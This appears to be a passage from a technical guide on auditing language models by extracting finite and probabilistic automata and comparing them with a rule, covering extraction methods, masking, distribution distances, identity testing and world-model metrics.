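Listing witnesses in order of length gives the auditor the simplest examples first, but a common fault can fill the whole list. In the running example, 369 witnesses have at most nine symbols and 792 have at most ten, so the first 500 have at most ten symbols. All 500 have the same cause. If the model had a second fault that appeared only after eleven symbols, an auditor who stopped at 500 would miss it.

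Such a list contains only short strings if the language has many short witnesses, but if these are scarce, as in the bracket experiment, it extends to lengths where the extracted automaton is less reliable. Counts from the list reflect how many strings of each kind exist rather than how often the model produces them. Taking one witness from each group removes most of this bias, and a random sample of longer witnesses can help check whether the groups look the same at greater lengths.

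### Earlier errors in recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent networks with perfect test scores had similar hidden errors. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it got 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction then produced seven counterexamples to its successive hypotheses, and the network was wrong on three of them, accepting 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net even though none contains an @ sign. Finding each of the three took less than four seconds, whereas random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

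A second network had learned balanced brackets from about 44,600 examples, nested up to eleven deep, and classified all of them correctly. Once the extracted automata reached a depth of eight, the next counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Weiss and colleagues think the network had begun to fit peculiarities of the few very deep examples in its training data. Although the training data covered this depth, it may have contained too few such examples for the network to learn the rule.

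Errors of this kind also occur when a model has to remember just one bit. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions that were each followed by a bit. An instruction was "write", "read" or "ignore", and the bit after a "read" had to match the last bit written. About 80 percent of the training instructions were "ignore". The transformers appeared to make no errors on new strings of the same kind.

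Liu and colleagues then tested the transformers on strings of the same length with unusual proportions of instructions. In the sparse strings, 98 percent of the instructions were "ignore", so the last write was often far away. The chance that the previous 100 instructions contained no write was about 37 percent, compared with about one in 38,000 in training. The dense strings had only 10 percent "ignore" instructions and many competing writes. The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds, and the error rates varied between training runs and between points in the same run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it was trained on only a twentieth as many strings.

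"Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling" calls these errors "attention glitches" and suggests several causes. A transformer finds the last write using attention, which gives each earlier position a weight. With many positions, the weights can become too spread out, and even sharply focused attention can put most of its weight on the wrong write. Across 10,625 trained transformers, better settings reduced the errors, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but only adding rare strings to the training data came close to removing them. With that data, 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

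### Where state tracking stands in 2026

Remembering a single bit is no longer a good example of what the best models fail at. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into four levels, according to how each step may change a variable. The rules discussed above fit into the first three:

| Kind of update | Rule that needs it | Leading models on long inputs |
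|---|---|---|
| each variable gets its value once | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | strong |
| a new value may replace the old one | flip-flops, the approval rule, brackets with a depth limit | strong |
| the new value depends on the old one, as in counting modulo a number | odd number of 1s | fall to chance |
| variables may swap values | none of those above | fall to chance |

The leading models in the test were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These inputs are far longer than the strings in any of the extraction experiments, so the result doesn't mean the models would fail at parity on 20 symbols.

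The same study trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers without explicit position information got worse as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length, and those with a common position encoding kept working up to roughly ten times that length. Models with a modern recurrent layer kept working on the first three levels. Recurrence therefore still has the advantage it had in 2023, at least for models trained directly on the task.

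The benchmark scores models on the final values of the variables, so it doesn't measure which strings a model can generate. But a model that computes the wrong state will often permit the wrong next symbols too. Open models in the study also did much better with some wordings than with others, even when the underlying updates were identical. An auditor who finds a fault using one choice of text for a and w should therefore repeat the witness with other wordings before attributing the fault to the rule.

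### Which errors to look for

The 2026 results support testing strings longer than those in the training data, but an auditor who tests only those would miss some errors. The parity transformer failed at a length of 13 symbols, although many of its training strings were longer, and the flip-flop errors occurred at exactly the training length.

The small transformers, both Byte Latent Transformers, and the leading models of 2026 all have trouble counting modulo a number. This is the most consistent pattern, but it has exceptions. For example, longer training fixed the small transformer on the rule requiring even numbers of 0s and 1s, which involves tracking two parities. Counting may be difficult because the answer is so sensitive to each symbol. Changing any single symbol reverses the answer for parity, while most changes to a flip-flop string don't affect the last read. In the 2026 study,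 the models trained on swaps did worse on sequences where more of the steps could affect the outcome.

The evidence that depth matters is more mixed. The smaller Byte Latent Transformer exceeded the depth limit, and the recurrent network failed on deeply nested brackets. But the small transformer trained on two bracket types made its published errors at depth zero, after a long row of brackets with no nesting. A test set that covered every depth but contained only short rows would have missed them.

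Rarity explains more of these cases than depth does, if rarity is measured over paths rather than the guide's states. Every bracket string starts and ends at depth zero, so that state is common, but strings rarely reached it after eight unnested pairs. The extracted automaton had a separate state for at least some such histories, whereas the guide assigns them all to depth zero. The auditor can look for such faults by choosing product pairs that generated strings seldom reach and running the model on several continuations from each. The flip-flop experiments support this approach, since adding rare strings to the training data reduced errors far more than enlarging the model did.

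Wrong decisions about when to stop are common in the published examples. The parity model excluded a permitted string and allowed forbidden ones, and other models stopped with brackets still open. This is partly due to the choice of languages. The parity rule never forbids a 0 or a 1, so a model can be too permissive only by stopping in the wrong place. The truncation rule can also contribute, so the auditor should check whether the probability of stopping at the disputed prefix is barely or far above the cutoff.

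## Comparing probabilities as well as permitted strings

Two models can permit the same strings and still break a rule at very different rates. Suppose a second model matches the one in the running example, but with the probabilities of a and w swapped after the first approval, so that a has 0.1 and w has 0.6. If the truncation rule keeps every symbol with a probability above zero, both models have the same three-state DFA, and comparing it with the guide yields the same witness strings. But the same calculation as before gives a violation rate of 30 percent for the second model, compared with 2.1 percent for the original. The extracted automaton has to record probabilities to capture this difference.

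### Automata that carry probabilities

Like a DFA, a probabilistic DFA (PDFA) has a start state and one next state for each pair of state and symbol. Each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol and stopping, instead of accepting or rejecting. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path, including the probability of stopping at the end. The original model is a PDFA with two states, one for the empty string and one for all strings that begin with *a*.

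A weighted automaton drops the requirement of a single path. The same string can follow several paths, and the automaton adds up their weights. With n states, it consists of a row α of n starting weights, an n × n matrix M for each symbol, and a column β of n stopping weights. The value of a string is

f(σ₁…σₘ) = α M(σ₁) … M(σₘ) β.

Every PDFA is a weighted automaton, but some weighted automata have no equivalent PDFA. For example, a weighted automaton might have two states that both loop on a, and start in each with probability 0.5. The first state stops with probability 0.5 at each step, and the second with probability 0.1. The longer a string gets, the more likely it came from the second state, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.243 after one a and 0.194 after two, and approaches 0.1 without reaching it. A PDFA would need a new state for each of these values.

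For some idealised transformers, a PDFA is enough. Yang and colleagues prove that when attention can pick out only one position, transformer language models define the same distributions as deterministic counter-free weighted automata, and that they can't define some distributions that nondeterministic ones can. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, so the theorem doesn't settle which kind of automaton suits them.

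### Extraction with a tolerance

L⋆ puts two prefixes in the same state if their rows in the table are identical. This rarely happens with probabilities, because a real network's probabilities differ slightly after almost every prefix. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore treat two rows as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t. Each entry is the probability of the last symbol of a string given the symbols before it. If the entries were probabilities of whole strings, the tolerance would not distinguish long strings, because their probabilities are close to zero.

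Being within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the probability of a is 0.50 after one prefix, 0.58 after a second and 0.66 after a third. With t = 0.1, the second prefix matches the first and the third, but those two don't match each other. The algorithm can group the second prefix with either one, and the choice can change the resulting automaton. Weiss and colleagues start from a rough grouping and split it until all prefixes in a group are within t of each other and each symbol leads from a group to only one group. Each group becomes a state, whose probabilities are the averages of its prefixes' probabilities, weighted by how likely each prefix is.

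In the running example, the extracted automaton has no writes when the tolerance is 0.1. The distribution over *a*, *w* and stop is (0.7, 0, 0.3) at the start and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) after an *a*. No entry differs by more than 0.1, so the algorithm never gives the string *a* its own row. It returns one state with the starting distribution, which generates only strings of *a*'s. The equivalence test uses the same tolerance, so it finds no counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm finds both states.

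Something similar happened in one of their experiments, with a network trained on a language with 20 symbols. Setting t = 0.1 produced a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's 37.6 percent of the time. With t = 0.05 and no cutoff for rare symbols, the algorithm found 152 states and the disagreement fell to 9.3 percent. With larger alphabets, a tolerance on single symbols can hide even larger differences. If one state gives probability 0.1 to each of ten tokens and another gives 0.1 to each of ten different tokens, no token's probability differs by more than 0.1, although the two states have no possible next token in common.

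The cutoff for rare symbols also matters for an audit. In most runs, Weiss and colleagues did not add rows for prefixes whose last symbol had a probability below 1 percent, because such symbols often lead to many useless states. The algorithm instead connects these symbols to an existing state. So if a model writes without approval once in 200 opportunities, the PDFA may show that it does so but not what it does next.

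The method worked best on networks that had learned small PDFAs. It recovered the exact structure of three languages with 9, 5 and 4 states in 15 to 73 seconds. These languages depend on the whole history, but an n-gram model predicts from only the last few symbols, so its most likely next symbol differed from the network's 12 to 19 percent of the time. On six harder languages from a prediction competition, n-grams did better than the extracted PDFAs. The predictions of PDFAs with about 5,000 states differed from the network's 30 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 44 percent for n-grams built from five million samples.

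### Sorting distributions into classes

*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) avoids arbitrary groupings by sorting the distributions into classes before extraction begins. Two prefixes belong to the same state if, after every possible continuation, their distributions fall into the same class. This relation is transitive because membership in the same class is transitive. It is also a congruence, meaning two equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol is added to both. The model's prefixes can therefore be grouped in exactly one way, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

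The auditor can define the classes in several ways. Quantisation divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and puts two distributions in the same class if each symbol's probability is in the same interval in both. With κ = 10, it separates the two states of the running example, since 0.7 and 0.6 are in different intervals. Distributions can also be grouped by how they rank the symbols from most to least probable, or only by which r symbols are most probable. The DFAs from the earlier sections also fit this scheme, with one class for each set of symbols that remains after truncation.

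Quantisation can separate two nearly equal probabilities while grouping two that are further apart. With κ = 10, it separates 0.599 from 0.601 but puts 0.601 and 0.699 in the same interval. It also puts 0 and 0.05 in the same interval, which is a problem when the difference between forbidden and rare symbols matters. In their paper on congruences, Carrasco and colleagues list a remedy, which is to combine quantisation with a requirement that both distributions give non-zero probability to the same symbols.

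The same paper shows that, even with a tolerance, a learner that groups the model's own prefixes can keep adding states forever when a tiny automaton would be accurate enough. For example, a model with a one-symbol alphabet might stop with probability 0.6 after 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on symbols, and with probability 0.4 after any other number. The gaps between the listed lengths keep growing. A one-state PDFA that always stops with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But the prefixes of the listed lengths all need separate groups, because the gaps after them differ, so for any two of them some continuation leads to 0.6 after one and 0.4 after the other.

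Coarser classes give smaller automata. Mayr and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 1,400 human TATA boxes, short stretches of DNA rich in the bases A and T, and extracted a PDFA for each of four definitions:

| Distributions are in the same class if they agree on | States |
|---|---|
| the interval of each probability, with ten intervals | 811 |
| the order of the symbols by probability | 299 |
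| the most probable symbol | 79 |
| whether A and T together are at least as likely as G and C | 54 |

All four extractions passed their final tests, so 54 states are enough for an auditor who needs only the comparison in the last row. Finer classes made the result worse on a network trained on file-system logs, where every run hit a limit of 10,000 seconds. With three intervals, the automaton had 660 states and was wrong on 3 percent of test logs, while with ten it had 7,289 states and was wrong on 62 percent. The run with ten intervals had made only one equivalence query when it hit the limit, compared with 326 for the run with three.

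Learning an automaton can also show that two models differ. Mayr and colleagues compared two transformers trained on malicious web requests, one with 27,000 parameters and one with 6.5 million. Both predicted the next character with more than 97 percent accuracy. Within 60 seconds, the algorithm returned an automaton showing that they favoured different first characters. An automaton extracted from either transformer alone still had many errors after 12,000 seconds.

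### Spectral extraction

Another way to extract a weighted automaton uses linear algebra instead of grouping prefixes. The Hankel matrix of a model has a row for each prefix p and a column for each suffix s, and its entry is the probability f(ps) of the combined string. Part of the matrix for the running example is:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix w |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
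| a | 0.21 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| aa | 0.126 | 0.0756 | 0.0126 |
| aw | 0.021 | 0.0126 | 0.0021 |

The row for aa is 0.6 times the row for a, and the row for aw is 0.1 times the row for a, because the model behaves the same way after all three prefixes. The first row isn't a multiple of the others, so the matrix has rank 2, meaning that two rows are enough to build the rest. The rank of the full Hankel matrix equals the smallest number of states a weighted automaton for the model can have. If the rank is infinite, no such automaton exists.

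For a real network the steps are:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes, and fill in the matrix H.
2. Compute a singular value decomposition, which splits H into components ordered by size, and keep the r largest, so that H ≈ U D Vᵀ.
3. For each symbol σ, fill in a second matrix H(σ) with the entries f(pσs).
4. Compute the transition matrix M(σ) = D^(−1/2) Uᵀ H(σ) V D^(−1/2).
5. Read the starting weights from the row of U D^(1/2) for the empty prefix, and the stopping weights from the column of D^(1/2) Vᵀ for the empty suffix.

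If H has rank r and covers enough strings, the automaton is exact. Otherwise, dropping the smaller components introduces errors, and the automaton can assign strings negative values or values that don't sum to 1. Weiss and colleagues preferred PDFAs partly for this reason. For their nine-state language, the spectral method always predicted the network's most likely symbol, but its best automaton had 80 states.

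*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes spectral extraction for transformers. It first rewrites attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals of the attention weights and values. But these totals depend on the query vector at the current position, so the network must recompute them from the start of the sequence for each new symbol. Spectral extraction needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can skip the rewrite.

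The size of the matrix H is harder to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues use all strings up to a maximum length as prefixes and suffixes. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, H has about 4.2 million entries. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of one, it has 2.5 billion. For the spectral method, Weiss and colleagues instead use at most 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes, which keeps the matrix small but can leave out the strings needed to detect a state.

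### Can a compact weighted automaton fit a language model?

Experiments on large language models are somewhat encouraging. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices similar to H from logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Each row represents a history, and each column represents a possible continuation and one token after it. They used up to 10,000 histories and up to 10,000 continuations. For OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536).

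If the exponent is above 0.5, any chosen accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the matrix grows, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so the structure isn't simply a result of the architecture.

But 0.536 is only just above the threshold, and the fixed rank can be enormous. If the power law held exactly and continued forever, capturing 90 percent of the matrix's squared size would take a rank of about 4 × 10¹³. Approximating the model's predictions may take a much lower rank. Golowich and colleagues measured the prediction error directly for ranks from 5 to 500 and found that it also fell steadily as the rank increased. They then generated continuations of a prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated, scrambled prompts, and these were closer to the true distribution than an earlier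 training checkpoint's were.

This is still only indirect evidence for weighted automata. A model whose logit matrix has exactly low rank is equivalent to a network whose state is a short vector. Each token multiplies the vector by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton, but a softmax function then turns the result into probabilities. According to a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the logits have much more structure than the raw probabilities, which are the entries of the Hankel matrix. The average error can also be low even when errors on rare symbols are large, and those may be the symbols the guide forbids.

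### What a mask does to probabilities

When the guide serves as a mask, the system sets the probability of each forbidden symbol to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Carrasco and colleagues describe this as a synchronised product of the model and the guide. In the running example, only one of the reachable pairs changes:

| Pair (model, guide) | a | w | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
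| (0, 0), start | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1), after a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0), after a permitted w | 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 | 0 | 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 |

The masked system therefore generates aw with probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.0233.

Another way to enforce the rule is to let the model generate freely and discard every string that breaks it. The remaining strings follow the model's distribution conditional on compliance. The model generates aw with probability 0.021 and complies with probability 1 − 0.7/34, or about 0.9794, so the conditional probability of aw is 0.021/0.9794, or about 0.0214.

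The two methods permit the same strings but give them different probabilities, because they redistribute the probability of forbidden strings differently. The mask acts when the model is about to write again after aw, and moves that probability to other strings that begin with aw. Discarding spreads it over all permitted strings in proportion to their original probabilities:

| String | Model alone | With the mask | After discarding violations |
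|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3063 |
| a | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2144 |
| aw | 0.021 | 0.0233 | 0.0214 |
| awaw | 0.00126 | 0.00156 | 0.00129 |
| aww | 0.0021 | 0 | 0 |
| all strings with a write | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.158 |

The gap grows when the model breaks the rule more often. For the swapped model, the probability of aw is 0.126 without enforcement, 0.18 after discarding violations and 0.315 with the mask. An auditor who sees the masked system often stop after one write might conclude that the model is cautious, although without the mask it would more often have continued with a forbidden write than stopped. A mask can thus guarantee compliance but distort how often users see each permitted string. Discarding avoids this distortion but takes more computation, because the swapped model needs about 1.43 attempts per accepted string.

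### Learning the masked system

A mask also creates prefixes that can never occur. The underlying model still returns a distribution for such a prefix, and the 2023 congruence would compare those distributions too. It could therefore separate two states only because of what follows a symbol that the mask always blocks. Carrasco and colleagues changed the definition so that two prefixes are equivalent if both are possible or both are impossible, and if their distributions fall into the same class after every continuation that is possible for both. All distributions in a class must permit the same symbols.

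In the running example, the masked system has three states if the classes use ten intervals, because *a* has probability 0.7 at the start and about 0.667 after a permitted write. With two intervals those states merge, and the PDFA has the same structure as the guide without its dead state.

The Omit-Zero algorithm builds a discrimination tree as KV does, but each inner node can have a branch for every class instead of just yes and no. From each state, it follows only symbols with a non-zero probability and sends all others to a single undefined state. Counterexamples must also be possible strings, so when the model is a neural network, the algorithm looks for them by random walks through its current hypothesis. In tests on random PDFAs with 1,000 states and ten symbols, where each symbol had a 90 percent chance of being impossible, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as the standard version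 and about three times as fast as a version that recognised impossible strings only when it came to query them.

Carrasco and colleagues applied Omit-Zero to GPT-2 in two studies. One, described earlier, compared the fields GPT-2 favoured for a man and a woman, and changing the tokenizer setting changed the result. Even with a fixed setting, the numbers are hard to compare because each is a field's share of the probability divided between the two fields left after truncation. Medicine had a larger share for the woman, but the other remaining field was not the same as for the man, so the larger share doesn't show that GPT-2 gave medicine a higher probability for her.

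The other study tested how well a PDFA reproduces the masked model's probabilities. Carrasco and colleagues generated 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2 with a mask that allowed only digits, and another 10,000 from a PDFA that took 30 seconds to learn. They then ran standard tests of whether the two samples came from the same distribution, where a small p-value is evidence of a difference. They found no such evidence, with p-values of 0.64 when the numbers were sorted into 10 bins, 0.49 with 20 bins, and 0.86 for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distributions.

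They repeated the study with a mask that allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. With 10 bins, which mostly reflect the first decimal digit, the p-value was 0.76. With 20 bins and in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, the p-values were extremely small, so the PDFA roughly matched the distribution of the first digit but not the finer detail. Passing a test doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. With two samples of 10,000, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5 percent level rejects equality only if the observed cumulative distributions differ by about 1.9 percentage points or more at some value, so it would usually miss smaller differences.

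The automata that Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted from larger models record only which symbols survive truncation, so extending the comparison from permitted strings to probabilities has much less experimental support for such models.

### Distances between distributions

The auditor can measure how far apart two distributions P and Q are with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all strings x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of strings. If Q gives every forbidden string a probability of zero, the distance is therefore at least the violation rate of P. The distance between the original and the swapped model is about 0.40, although both permit the same strings.

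Small differences at each step can add up over a string. The one-state PDFA from the tolerance example is within 0.1 of the model on every symbol after every possible prefix. But its total variation distance from the model is 0.175, because it never generates a string that contains a write. Weiss and colleagues use "total variation distance" to mean the largest difference on a single next symbol, so an auditor should check which definition a paper uses before comparing figures.

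Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly Q predicts strings drawn from P:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all strings x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

If P generates a string to which Q gives probability zero, the sum is infinite. So when P is the unmasked model and Q follows the guide, the sum is infinite even if the model breaks the rule only once in a billion strings. An auditor could replace the zeros in Q with small positive numbers, but the result would then depend mostly on how small those numbers are.

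Relative entropy in the reverse direction is often finite. In the running example, its value relative to the unmasked model is about 0.0221 for the masked system and 0.0208 for discarding violations, which is the smallest value possible for any distribution over permitted strings. The total variation distance from the model is exactly 0.7/34, or about 0.0206, for both methods, so it can't be used to tell which one changes the model's preferences more.

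### Identity testing

Agarwal and colleagues propose a test of whether a model's distribution P is close to the distribution Q of a known weighted automaton, using only strings sampled from the model. The automaton could be an extracted PDFA or the guide with probabilities added. They measure closeness by the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is twice the total variation distance. The test sets a length θ such that longer strings are rare under Q. If too many of the model's strings are longer than θ, the test rejects the hypothesis that P is close to Q. Otherwise it compares the two distributions on strings of length at most θ with an existing test for finite sets.

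With k strings of length at most θ, a distance threshold of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples is proportional to

√k/ε² + (k/ln k) × ln(1/δ).

The paper doesn't give the constant of proportionality. Setting it to 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, gives:

| Alphabet and maximum length | Strings to distinguish | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols, length 20 | 2,097,151 | about 576,000 |
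| 50,000 tokens, length 3 | about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.15 × 10¹³ |

The test is feasible for the small alphabet, but checking outputs of at most three ordinary tokens would take more than eleven trillion samples. Agarwal and colleagues did not run their approach on real transformers, and they name this exponential growth in the number of samples as the main obstacle.

The test as defined is also impossible, because it must accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε, with no gap in between. Suppose Q generates a or w with probability 0.5 each, and the model generates a with probability p and w otherwise. The distance is then 2 × |p − 0.5|. With ε = 0.1, the test must accept p = 0.5499 and reject p = 0.5501. Telling these apart with 95 percent reliability takes about 67 million samples, but the formula gives only a few hundred. A difference ten times smaller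 requires a hundred times as many samples, so no fixed number is enough.

The algorithm relies on a test for finite sets that accepts distances below ε/3 and rejects distances above ε, but has no guaranteed outcome in between. The sketched proof does not close this gap, because it assumes that when the total distance is below ε, the shorter strings contribute less than ε/3. But the shorter strings can account for the entire distance if neither distribution generates longer ones. An auditor should therefore treat a result between ε/3 and ε as undecided.

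The published formula for θ also needs correcting. For the running example with ε = 0.1, it gives a maximum length of at most 6. Less than 3.3 percent of strings should be longer than the maximum, but the model continues with probability 0.7 at every step, so 0.7⁷, or 8.2 percent, are longer than 6. The correct maximum is 9, which allows 1,023 strings, and the sample formula then gives a sample size of about 3,600.

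An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can avoid much of this sampling. The total variation distance equals the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over strings x drawn from the model, where P(x) and Q(x) are the string's probabilities under the model and the automaton. The auditor samples strings, computes this value for each, and takes the average. Because each value lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that about 18,400 strings give the distance to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities must include any mask and truncation rule that was active during sampling, and they must refer to the same token sequences. If a hosted model returns only text, the auditor doesn't know P(x) and can't use this method, but can still estimate the violation rate from sampled outputs, as described earlier, with far fewer samples than identity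 testing needs.

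## What the audit adds to tests without an extracted automaton

An auditor who has a guide can test a model without extracting anything. The simplest test is to generate strings, run each one through the guide and count the rejections. It works on any model that returns text, and it directly estimates how often users would receive a forbidden string. Extraction is worth the extra work only if it finds or explains something that this test and a few others miss.

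### Sampling from the model and from the guide

If a share r of the model's strings breaks the rule, then n independent samples all follow it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

At the running example's violation rate of 2.1 percent, 145 strings are enough. If the probability of w after the first approval falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and that of a rises to 0.69, the auditor needs about 13,000 strings. A violation takes two writes in a row, so making writes ten times rarer makes violations about 90 times rarer.

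An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can do much better by also comparing the next-symbol labels along each sampled string. If every symbol with nonzero probability counts as possible, this comparison reveals the fault on any string that contains a write.

| | w has probability 0.1 | w has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that break the rule | 1 in 49 | 1 in 4,330 |
| Samples for a 95% chance of a violation | 145 | about 13,000 |
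| Strings that contain a write | 17.5% | 2.3% |
| Samples for a 95% chance of a wrong label | 16 | 132 |

But the truncation rule can hide the fault from an audit. With the lower write probability, a and stop together have probability 0.99, so top-p at 0.95 drops w. The extracted automaton then accepts only strings of a's, and comparing it with the guide reveals missing strings such as aw but no forbidden ones. That result is correct if the deployed system also uses top-p at 0.95. If the system samples from the full distribution, the audit has missed a real fault that 13,000 ordinary samples would probably have exposed. With top-p at 0.995, the rule keeps w, and L⋆ finds the three-state automaton as easily as before, because the rarity of a permitted symbol doesn't affect the answer to a membership query. Neither test can replace the other, because sampling can miss rare faults and extraction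 can't find faults that depend on symbols the truncation rule removes.

An auditor can also use an extracted automaton to predict errors on strings that nobody has sampled, whereas a wrong label shows an error on only one prefix. Bhattamishra and colleagues found errors this way in small transformers whose 1,000 samples had all followed the rule.

To look for over-restrictive errors, the auditor generates strings from the guide and checks whether each one is in the model's truncated support, because samples from the model can't show what it leaves out. In the original example with top-p at 0.9, the model never writes. With a stopping probability of 0.3, as before, 38 percent of the guide's strings contain a write, so seven strings are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding the omission.

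Rare omissions take far longer to find by sampling. The parity transformer wrongly ruled out 001 followed by ten 0s as the beginning of a string. An auditor who sampled strings from the process that generated the transformer's training data would need more than 24,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of testing that beginning at least once.

### Testing the state structure without extraction

The guide can also supply pairs of prefixes that test whether the model tracks the right state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Sequence compression tests whether the model permits the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state of the guide. Sequence distinction tests whether the model separates two prefixes that lead to different states.

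Suppose the prefixes s₁ and s₂ lead to the guide states q₁ and q₂. The guide's boundary between q₁ and q₂ is the set of shortest continuations that it permits from q₁ but not from q₂. "Shortest" here means that every shorter beginning of the continuation is permitted from both. The model's boundary between s₁ and s₂ has the same definition, with the model's own permissions. Two scores compare them:

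- Boundary recall is the share of the guide's boundary that the model also permits after s₁ and not after s₂.
- Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that the guide also permits from q₁ and not from q₂.

For compression, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so the guide's boundary is empty. Precision is then 1 if the model's boundary is empty too, and 0 otherwise. For distinction, the auditor reports both scores. The running example fails both tests:

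| Test | s₁ and s₂ | After which prefix may w come next? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| compression | aw and the empty string | guide: neither; model: only aw | precision 0 |
| distinction | a and aw | guide: only a; model: both | recall 0 |
| distinction | a and the empty string | guide: only a; model: only a | recall 1 |

The result of the compression test can depend on the order of the prefixes. If the empty string comes first, the test passes, because everything the model permits at the start is also permitted after aw. A failed compression test always exposes a real error, for the same reason that an extra state does.

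These tests can catch errors that a check of single next symbols would mostly miss. Vafa and colleagues use the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 high, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a valid move in more than 99 percent of positions. Because this model treats all prefixes alike, its distinction recall is zero, but it would pass every compression test, so an auditor needs both measures.

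In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The guide's state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states. L⋆nsp can handle only a few thousand states in practice, so it cannot extract an automaton this large, but sampling pairs of prefixes is still easy. A turn counted as permitted if the model assigned it a probability above 0.01.

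| Training routes | Top prediction is a valid turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The low recall in the first two rows may come partly from the choice of guide, which permits any valid route, while those models were trained only on efficient ones. A model that had learned exactly the shortest routes would also exclude many continuations that the guide permits. The choice of guide doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

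Models with better scores also handled detours better. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with random valid ones and measured how often it still produced a valid route. For the shortest-paths model, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent with detours at 1 percent of steps, and to 8 percent with detours at 10 percent. The random-walks model made no errors with detours at 10 percent of steps, and 74 percent of its routes were valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

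Results for the board game Othello followed the same pattern. A transformer trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00, while one trained on synthetic games reached 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10 percent of the models' moves, the championship model finished 5 percent of its games without an illegal move, and the synthetic model finished 97 percent.

The threshold for counting a symbol as permitted affects these measures as strongly as the truncation rule affects extraction. When the threshold for the random-walks model was lowered from 0.1 to one in a million, compression precision rose from 0.16 to 0.99 and distinction recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11, because nearly every symbol counts as permitted at the lowest threshold. An auditor who reported only compression could therefore make the model look poor or almost perfect by choosing the threshold.

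Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set but rejected it after the other. The best score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although the paper's text gives every model a score below 40 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 state-tracking benchmark described earlier has more current results.

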